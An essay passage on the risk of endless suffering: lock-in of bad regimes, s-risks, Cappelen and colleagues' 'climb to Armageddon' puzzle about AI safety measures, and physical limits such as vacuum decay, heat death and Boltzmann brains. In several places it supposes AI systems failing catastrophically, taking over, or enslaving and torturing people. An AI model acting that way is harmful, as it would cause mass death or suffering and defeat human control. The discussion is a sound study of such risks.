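In the middle column, two-thirds of the risk of hell falls in the first century and practically none after the first thousand years. Once the world reaches the good state, living for another billion years adds no risk. Halving the yearly chance of hell before then would nearly halve the total risk. For someone who fears a very long life, the danger therefore depends mostly on which state the world settles into, and hardly at all on how long they live.

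The argument from endless time applies again in the last column. A lasting state is safe over astronomical time only if its own yearly risk keeps falling fast enough, and existential security requires the same.

Error correction preserves bad values just as well as good ones. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The stored originals, the daily checks and the loyal enforcers would work as well for him as for Madison. His subjects might not object, because a ruler who could design new people could make them love the regime. People might also make their own beliefs permanent, as a zealot might choose to become unable to doubt.

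### How soon the future could settle

MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to shrink by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. That would make this century extraordinarily important, but about two-thirds of the variance would remain.

MacAskill thinks a regime could begin to lock itself in well before it has the technology to last forever. A world government that can very probably hold power for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and use those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

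Whether this succeeds depends on how the risk changes from one stage to the next. If the chance of losing power is 10% in the first stage and halves with each later stage, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. If the chance stays at 10% per stage, the regime is certain to fall eventually, even though each stage is twice as long as the one before. It still has about a 6% chance of lasting more than a billion years, which is permanent for all practical purposes.

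MacAskill's case for expecting this soon depends heavily on AGI arriving within decades and setting off very rapid technological progress. A small lead could then become overwhelming power, and leaders who no longer expected to die would have more reason to hold on to it. He adds that rulers have often tried to make their ideology permanent. In the Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229, Pope Innocent III's forces killed about 200,000 people to wipe out the Cathars, a dissenting Christian sect. By 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe.

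That history supports his claim that people will try, but it is weaker evidence about whether they will succeed, since the medieval papacy eventually lost its hold over much of Europe.

### How a hellish state could arise

Althaus and Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) defines suffering risks, or s-risks, as risks of events that cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. Such suffering can occur even in a future where most beings are happy. The paper gives the example of a future with 10^25 unhappy beings and 10^35 happy ones. Only one being in ten billion is unhappy, but the unhappy beings outnumber all the people who have ever lived by about a hundred trillion to one.

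Such suffering could be a by-product. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* gives factory farming as a precedent. People killed at least ten billion land animals for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020, mostly without wanting any of them to suffer. A civilisation spread across many stars might use enormous numbers of digital minds as workers, or run detailed simulations of evolution, and care as little about any suffering this caused.

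Other hells would be deliberate. MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become world dictators are also more likely than average to be sadists or psychopaths, who might torture their enemies for entertainment. Althaus and Gloor say threats could cause suffering without sadism. If only one side in a conflict cares about suffering, the other can threaten to create it, and might carry out the threat. Suffering might also arise without anyone causing it, and continue because nobody makes stopping it a priority, as with wild animals today.

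Althaus and Gloor argue that although each of these scenarios may be improbable, the chance that at least one happens could be fairly high. That depends on how improbable they are. With twenty independent scenarios, the chance that at least one happens is 18% if each has a 1% chance, but 0.002% if each has a one in a million chance. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities. DiGiovanni considers the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction. Althaus and Gloor expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering, but they reject the ratio of a million to one that some of their acquaintances suggested, because nobody knows enough to be so confident.

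### What might prevent it

DiGiovanni argues that to influence events a billion years away, people may only have to influence which lasting state the world enters. If the world enters one soon, they need to foresee only the next few steps. He admits that it may still be very hard to tell which states are dangerous. The other approach is to leave later generations better placed to act on what they learn, for instance by spreading a strong norm against taking any risk of immense suffering.

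More specific proposals include AI designs that are less prone to destructive conflict, better security at AI laboratories, and political institutions that encourage compromise. DiGiovanni doesn't think it is enough to make AI do what people intend, because such a system would also obey a sadist. A system that doesn't do what people intend might still cause no suffering.

The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends focusing first on preventing the worst AI failures, an approach Althaus and Gloor call worst-case AI safety. They think this may be easier than creating a utopia, because a utopia needs a great many things to go right, while there may be many acceptable ways to avoid the worst.

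People might instead try to prevent hell by locking in their best idea of a good future. MacAskill argued against this in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, because errors that nobody can see yet could become permanent. A narrower lock-in that ruled out only torture and endless captivity would carry less of this risk. But MacAskill warns in the Forethought essay that a few minimal norms could lead step by step to a much more restrictive settlement, so the lock-in would have to stay narrow for as long as it lasted.

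### The climber who is bound to fall

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, a paper subtitled "A Climb to Armageddon?", argue that safety measures may make a catastrophe worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but could not save her from falling. Without the chalk she breaks a few bones, and with it she may die. Their argument about AI has four premises:

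1. AI will certainly fail at some point. They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached at its first failure.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

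Cappelen and colleagues present a puzzle in the form of an argument that we shouldn't adopt safety measures. They invite anyone who finds this conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous.

Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this for three reasons. Safety depends on the people who write the rules and the code, and there is a limit to how reliable they can become. Safety also gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, just as hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye may be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. Causing damage takes no such precision. And even if safety usually improved fast enough, it would sometimes fall behind by chance, and the later this happened,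 the worse the results would be.

If reliability has an upper limit, the yearly risk of a fall never drops below some minimum, so a climber who never stops is certain to fall eventually. The case for lock-in gives a reason to think the climb might end. Suppose the climber has a 1% chance each year of reaching a safe ledge, a lasting state in which AI no longer threatens anyone, and that the damage from a fall is proportional to the years she has been climbing.

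| Yearly chance of a fall | Chance of reaching the ledge | Average years climbed before a fall | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 33 | 22 |
| 1% | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 91% | 91 | 8 |

Halving the chance of a fall from 2% to 1% slightly increases the expected damage, much as Cappelen and colleagues fear. Cutting it to 0.1% reduces the damage by nearly two-thirds. Safety measures can therefore do harm if they are too weak. The calculation leaves out the value of the good years on the way up and of life on the ledge, and it assumes the ledge is not itself hellish.

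The second premise may also have a limit. Any fall from above a certain height kills a climber, so falling from higher is no worse. Extinction might be a similar limit for AI. Cappelen and colleagues reply that it isn't clear there is a maximum, since AI could also enslave and torture people forever. Their argument therefore keeps applying as AI grows more powerful only if some failures are worse than extinction. If extinction is the worst that can happen, once AI can cause it, delaying the failure further only adds good years.

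Holists object that the first failure isn't all that matters. In one example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times deadlier, but is obviously right. Cappelen and colleagues agree about the terrorist, but answer that nobody can be sure of an AI Armageddon, because a superintelligent system might ignore us. Their reply is fair, though it also makes their own first premise less certain, even though what they count as a failure is far less severe than Armageddon.

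Holists also point to what AI could do for people before it fails. Suppose each year before the failure brings a benefit b and adds c to the damage the failure will do, and the yearly chance of failure is p. Failure then takes 1/p years on average, so the expected value of the whole period, including the failure, is (b − c)/p. A safety measure that halves p doubles this value, which makes the expected outcome better if b is larger than c and worse if b is smaller. Cappelen and colleagues think such calculations are too speculative to rely on, but anyone who accepts their conclusion has in effect assumed that c is larger. If the damage instead grows with the square of the number of years before failure, a tenfold cut in p multiplies the expected benefits by ten and the expected damage by a hundred.

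The remaining reply is to limit the damage when prevention fails. Cappelen and colleagues think the same human limits that hinder prevention also hinder mitigation, and that undoing damage is usually harder than avoiding it. But they concede that some measures both prevent and mitigate harm. Handles fixed to the rock would make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she did, so she might be better off with them even though she climbed higher. Worst-case AI safety is such a measure if it makes systems less likely to cause extreme suffering when they fail, however powerful they have become.

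## Dangers set by physics

A civilisation that had corrected every error and reached a safe state would still be made of matter and need energy, and it could not change the laws of physics. If those laws give everything a constant chance of destruction each year, no amount of care can reduce the yearly risk below that level. The argument from endless time depends on a minimum risk of this kind.

### A bubble that destroys all matter

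The Higgs field fills all of space and gives many particles their mass. Its present value sits at a low point of energy, like a ball in a hollow on a hillside. If a lower point exists, the field has a small chance of reaching it by quantum tunnelling. The change would start in a microscopic bubble and grow at almost the speed of light. Physicists call this vacuum decay, and they call a vacuum that can decay metastable. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* explains that matter as we know it could not exist inside the bubble.

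Nobody knows for certain whether the deeper valley exists. The strength of the Higgs field's interaction with itself, λ, changes with energy, and the top quark, the heaviest known particle, lowers it. If λ falls below zero at high energies, the valley exists. According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), the vacuum is metastable if the top quark's mass is above about 171.5 GeV (a unit of particle mass), with an uncertainty of 0.4. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) gives the measured mass as 172.4 GeV, with an uncertainty of 0.7. Metastability therefore looks more likely, but full stability is still possible. Hiller, Höhne and colleagues estimate in *Vacuum Stability in the Standard Model and Beyond* (2024) that measurements two to three times more precise would settle the question.

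If the vacuum is metastable, the chance that a bubble forms in a given region is proportional to e^(−B), where B = 8π²/(3|λ|) and λ is at its lowest value. *Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model* (Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz, 2017) puts that value at −0.0138, which makes B about 1,900 and e^(−B) about 10^(−826). If λ were half as far below zero, B would double and e^(−B) would be about 10^(−1652). Small uncertainties in the measured masses therefore become enormous uncertainties in the vacuum's lifetime. Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz estimate that lifetime at 10^161 years, with a 95% range from 10^65 to 10^1383 years.

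The figure of 10^161 years describes a universe whose expansion keeps slowing down, so our yearly risk is not one in 10^161. A bubble can destroy the Earth only if it forms close enough to get here. In a slowing universe, the region from which bubbles can arrive grows without limit, and the yearly risk rises with the cube of time. The expansion of our universe is speeding up, which physicists attribute to dark energy, a form of energy that seems to belong to space itself. If dark energy stays constant, distant regions recede too fast for their bubbles ever to reach us, and the yearly risk levels off. The formulas in *Investigating the near-criticality of the Higgs boson* (2013), applied to the rate that Andreassen and colleagues found, then give a yearly risk of about one in 10^615.

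An event with a constant risk is certain to happen eventually, so *Cosmological Aspects of Higgs Vacuum Metastability* (Markkanen, Rajantie and Stopyra, 2018) calls the decay of a metastable vacuum inevitable. But over any period discussed in arguments about the future, the risk is practically zero. Newer estimates agree on this, although they differ by hundreds of powers of ten. *Higgs criticality in and beyond the Standard Model* (Steingasser, 2024) includes gravity and estimates the vacuum's lifetime at 10^983 years, with a range that starts at 10^553. *On the renormalization-group analysis of the SM* (Bednyakov, Fedoruk and Kazakov, 2025) puts the chance that the vacuum would already have decayed at one in 10^574, give or take 152 in the exponent.

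All these calculations assume that the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, holds at energies roughly ten trillion times those of the Large Hadron Collider. Andreassen and colleagues warn that unknown particles could allow faster decay, so nobody can sensibly put a lower limit on the lifetime.

The Earth's long survival doesn't show that vacuum decay is rare, because nobody could observe a region that had decayed. Tegmark and Bostrom point out in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that the Earth could have survived this long even if decay struck a typical region every 10,000 years. They use the date of the Earth's formation to estimate the risk instead. If decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, so they infer that the risk is below about one in a billion a year. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*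 objects that if catastrophes strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving a given period doesn't depend on when it formed. This objection is weaker for vacuum decay, which would also destroy the gas from which later planets form.

| Estimate of the yearly risk | Yearly risk | Over a billion years | Over a trillion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreassen and colleagues' central value | 1 in 10^615 | 1 in 10^606 | 1 in 10^603 |
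| Dangerous end of their 95% range | 1 in 10^228 | 1 in 10^219 | 1 in 10^216 |
| Tegmark and Bostrom's upper limit | 1 in a billion | 63% | practically 100% |

The last row is based on what observation has excluded and the others on what theory predicts. Anyone who relies on the smaller numbers is trusting a theory far beyond the conditions where anyone has tested it. That is probably the better bet, but it is the same kind of trust as believing a storage company's calculated failure rate.

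People could not lower the risk of vacuum decay, though they might be able to raise it. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed physicists on whether advanced technology could trigger a decay. Backup copies would help only if the expansion of space had carried them so far apart that no single bubble of decay could reach them all, but copies that far apart could never replace one another.

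### Thinking ever more slowly

Energy will run short long before a bubble is likely to arrive. The last ordinary stars will burn out in about 100 trillion years. After that, anything alive will have to use energy it has stored. Once everything has reached the same temperature, a state physicists call heat death, no heat will flow to power machines or thought.

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way for life to go on thinking forever with a finite store of energy. He assumed that a creature at temperature T can think at a rate proportional to T while using energy at a rate proportional to T². Colder creatures therefore think more slowly but use less energy per thought. Waste heat is a problem, because a very cold body can radiate it only at a rate proportional to T³. Dyson proposed that the creature hibernate to stay within this limit. If it is awake for a share of the time proportional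 to T, its average rate of thought is proportional to T² and its average energy use to T³, which is just low enough for it to radiate the waste heat.

If the creature cools so that T is proportional to t^(−3/8), where t is time, its rate of thought falls as 1/t^(3/4) and its energy use falls as 1/t^(9/8). Both have the same form as the hazards k/t^α, so the same test applies. The creature has infinitely many thoughts, because that exponent is below 1, but uses a finite amount of energy, because that exponent is above 1. Its total experience doubles each time the universe becomes 16 times as old. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could last for ever on about as much energy as the Sun gives off in eight hours.

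The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman replied in 2000 that this fails in an accelerating universe. Such a universe never gets completely cold, because the horizon beyond which nothing can reach an observer gives off faint radiation. With the present amount of dark energy, the radiation's temperature would be about 2 × 10^(−30) degrees above absolute zero. A creature can't stay colder than its surroundings without spending energy, so the energy needed for each thought stops falling. Acceleration also carries other galaxies out of reach, so the creature can't gather more fuel. Krauss and Starkman added that hibernation would fail even without acceleration, because the alarm clock that wakes the creature uses energy every time.

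A finite number of thoughts can still be very large. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. If a civilisation could turn the whole mass of the Sun into energy and use it at the horizon's temperature, it could erase about 10^100 bits. That would give a mind that erased 10^20 bits per second of experience about 3 × 10^72 years of experience. Some computers could in principle work without erasing anything, but correcting errors means erasing them, so a mind that needs to stay intact must still use some energy for erasure.

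Krauss and Starkman's argument depends on dark energy lasting, and recent measurements cast some doubt on this. In March 2025 the DESI collaboration, which maps galaxies with a telescope in Arizona, reported that its data, combined with other observations, fit a weakening dark energy better than a constant one. The preference was between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which supernova data the team included, short of the five that physicists usually require before claiming a discovery.

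If dark energy faded to zero, the temperature floor would disappear, and Dyson's proposal would face only the other objections. But bubbles could then arrive from an ever larger region, so the yearly risk of vacuum decay would rise instead of levelling off. Dark energy could also become negative and pull the universe back together. Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025) fitted a model of this kind to the new data and found that, under the model, the universe would collapse in about 20 billion years. But fitting past data doesn't establish what dark energy will do next, and the same data are consistent with very different futures.

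### How long matter lasts

A mind also has to be made of something. Many theories that unify the forces of nature predict that protons, which are in every atom, eventually decay. The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan has never detected this, which puts the average lifetime above about 2.4 × 10^34 years for one of the most widely predicted kinds of decay.

Suppose a proton's half-life is 10^35 years. The Sun contains roughly 10^57 protons, and halving that number 190 times leaves less than one, so all of them would probably be gone within about 2 × 10^37 years. Careful maintenance can move material from a damaged copy to a good one, but it cannot stop the total supply from halving. To survive forever, a mind needs a slowly growing number of backups, and eventually the remaining matter could not hold them.

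If protons never decay, dense objects may still evaporate. Stephen Hawking showed in the 1970s that black holes slowly lose mass by giving off particles, and one as heavy as the Sun would take about 10^67 years to disappear. In 2025 Heino Falcke, Michael Wondrak and Walter van Suijlekom argued that other objects evaporate in a similar way, because strong gravity can pull apart the pairs of particles that briefly appear in empty space. They calculated that a white dwarf, the remnant the Sun will leave, would last at most about 10^78 years. Earlier estimates, which left this process out, had reached 10^1100 years. Their method gives about 10^90 years for the Moon or a human body.

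This result is less secure than Hawking's. Ferreiro, Navarro-Salas and Pla criticised the group's earlier work on the effect, and doubted that the approximation behind it shows that gravity creates particles. If the critics are right, cold remnants could last much longer, provided protons are stable.

### The same limits on hell

A captor, like anyone else, needs matter, energy and a stable vacuum. If any of these eventually fails, no hellish state can last for ever. A universe that allowed Dyson's proposal would be worse in this respect, because a captor could use a finite store of energy to make a prisoner suffer through infinitely many moments.

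These limits come far too late to protect anyone in practice. If the yearly risk of hell stays at one in ten million, and the only way to die is vacuum decay, with a yearly risk of one in 10^615, the person is practically certain to end up in hell first and would remain there for an unimaginably long time.

The physical limits remove the infinite expected loss that made a one in a trillion chance of endless torment look no better than one in ten million. If the torment can last at most 3 × 10^72 years, the smaller chance has an expected loss 100,000 times lower, so reducing the risk is worthwhile again. But a one in a trillion chance of torment that long still means 3 × 10^60 expected years of suffering, which would outweigh any ordinary good on a simple additive view. Someone who thinks that tiny, groundless probabilities should not govern a life still needs a reason other than these physical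 limits to ignore them.

### A universe that returns to every state

The argument from endless time applies again only if the universe has no such end. In 1890 the mathematician Henri Poincaré proved that some systems must return, again and again, almost exactly to where they started. His proof considers the set of all states very close to the present one. As time passes, this set moves through the space of possible states and changes shape, but the laws of mechanics keep its volume the same. If the whole space has a finite volume, the set must eventually overlap a place where it has been before. Because the laws also work backwards, an overlap between two later positions implies an overlap with the starting position, so some of the states have returned. A fuller version of the proof shows that nearly all of them return.

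Lisa Dyson, Matthew Kleban and Leonard Susskind applied this idea to the universe in 2002. If dark energy is constant, a horizon encloses everything an observer can ever see, and the region inside behaves like a sealed box at a fixed temperature. The box has a finite number of states, around e^(10^120), so it would return close to every earlier state, including today's, after roughly e^(10^120) years. Dyson, Kleban and Susskind found this disturbing because far more of the returns that contain life would differ from our orderly universe than resemble it. They suspected that one of the assumptions was wrong.

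The argument that everything that has ever happened will happen again, including the worst of it, assumes that dark energy stays constant forever, that a region has finitely many states and nothing leaks out of it, and that the vacuum never decays. At a chance of one in 10^615 a year, vacuum decay would almost certainly destroy all matter before events could recur, because recurrence would take about e^(10^120) years, which is far longer than 10^615 years.

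A single mind could form by chance sooner than the whole universe would return to an earlier state. Random motion in a warm box occasionally assembles any object, and the chance falls as e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy needed to make the object, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At the horizon's temperature, a one-kilogram brain, which physicists call a Boltzmann brain, would appear about once in 10^(10^69) years. Vacuum decay would almost certainly reach our region before one appeared. Elsewhere, though, space would expand faster than the rare bubbles of decayed vacuum could fill it, so these minds might go on appearing somewhere for ever.

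If random minds kept appearing for ever, they would vastly outnumber ordinary ones, and most would have jumbled experiences. The physicist Don Page thinks our orderly experiences are therefore evidence against a universe that lasts. His paper *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?* concludes that the universe probably decays faster than it grows. Because the volume of space would eventually double about every four billion years, the chance of decay would have to be more than about one in six billion a year, vastly higher than the Standard Model predicts.

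This is a bold conclusion to draw from the fact that people's thoughts make sense. It assumes that each of us is a random draw from all the observers who will ever exist, which many philosophers reject. The decay must also be fast enough to outpace expansion but slow enough for us to be here, which requires a coincidence. In one mechanism from Page's *Possible Anthropic Support for a Decaying Universe* (2009), a particle's mass would have to take the right value to within about 0.6%. Boddy, Carroll and Pollack argued in 2014 for a less drastic solution, in which empty space eventually settles into a quantum state where nothing happens, so it produces no random minds. Their argument requires infinitely many possible states, whereas recurrence requires a finite number.

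### Whether the person would come back

*On immortality*, a post by Algon, argued that everyone would reappear given endless time. Algon later added that the replies had made this seem less likely, which was a relief because an infinite universe full of minds would be "a terrible place". The fear is that a person who died long ago might wake up again in torment.

Bricker (1985) argues in *On Living Forever* that a person could survive an infinite gap in time only if the stages of their life before and after it had the right sort of psychological continuity and connectedness. Sudden changes need not break the connection, since a person could swallow a pill containing all the knowledge in an encyclopedia and still be themselves. People also don't have to remember their whole past, as long as a chain of overlapping memories leads back to it.

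A mind that appeared by chance might fail this test even if it had a dead person's character and apparent memories. People usually count something as a memory only if the remembered event helped to cause it, and random motion would produce this mind whether or not the person had ever lived. The philosopher Christian Loew nevertheless argues in "Boltzmannian Immortality" that if people can survive death at all, duplicates in the distant future would almost surely let them survive. One of Algon's critics thought that there was no fact to discover, and that identifying with a future duplicate is a choice about one's own attitude.

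Even someone who accepts Loew's view should not expect an eternal hell. By the same rule, each extra kilogram that random motion has to assemble multiplies the waiting time by about 10^(10^69). A bare brain that dissolves at once is therefore far more common than a brain with a body, a prison and a captor. Nearly all of these minds would last only a moment, and many would be too disordered to suffer much. Over endless time, both painful and pleasant moments would still add up without limit, and they would matter to whoever felt them.

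If this is how the universe works, the same minds will form whatever a person does and however long they live, so the prospect is no reason to choose a shorter life.
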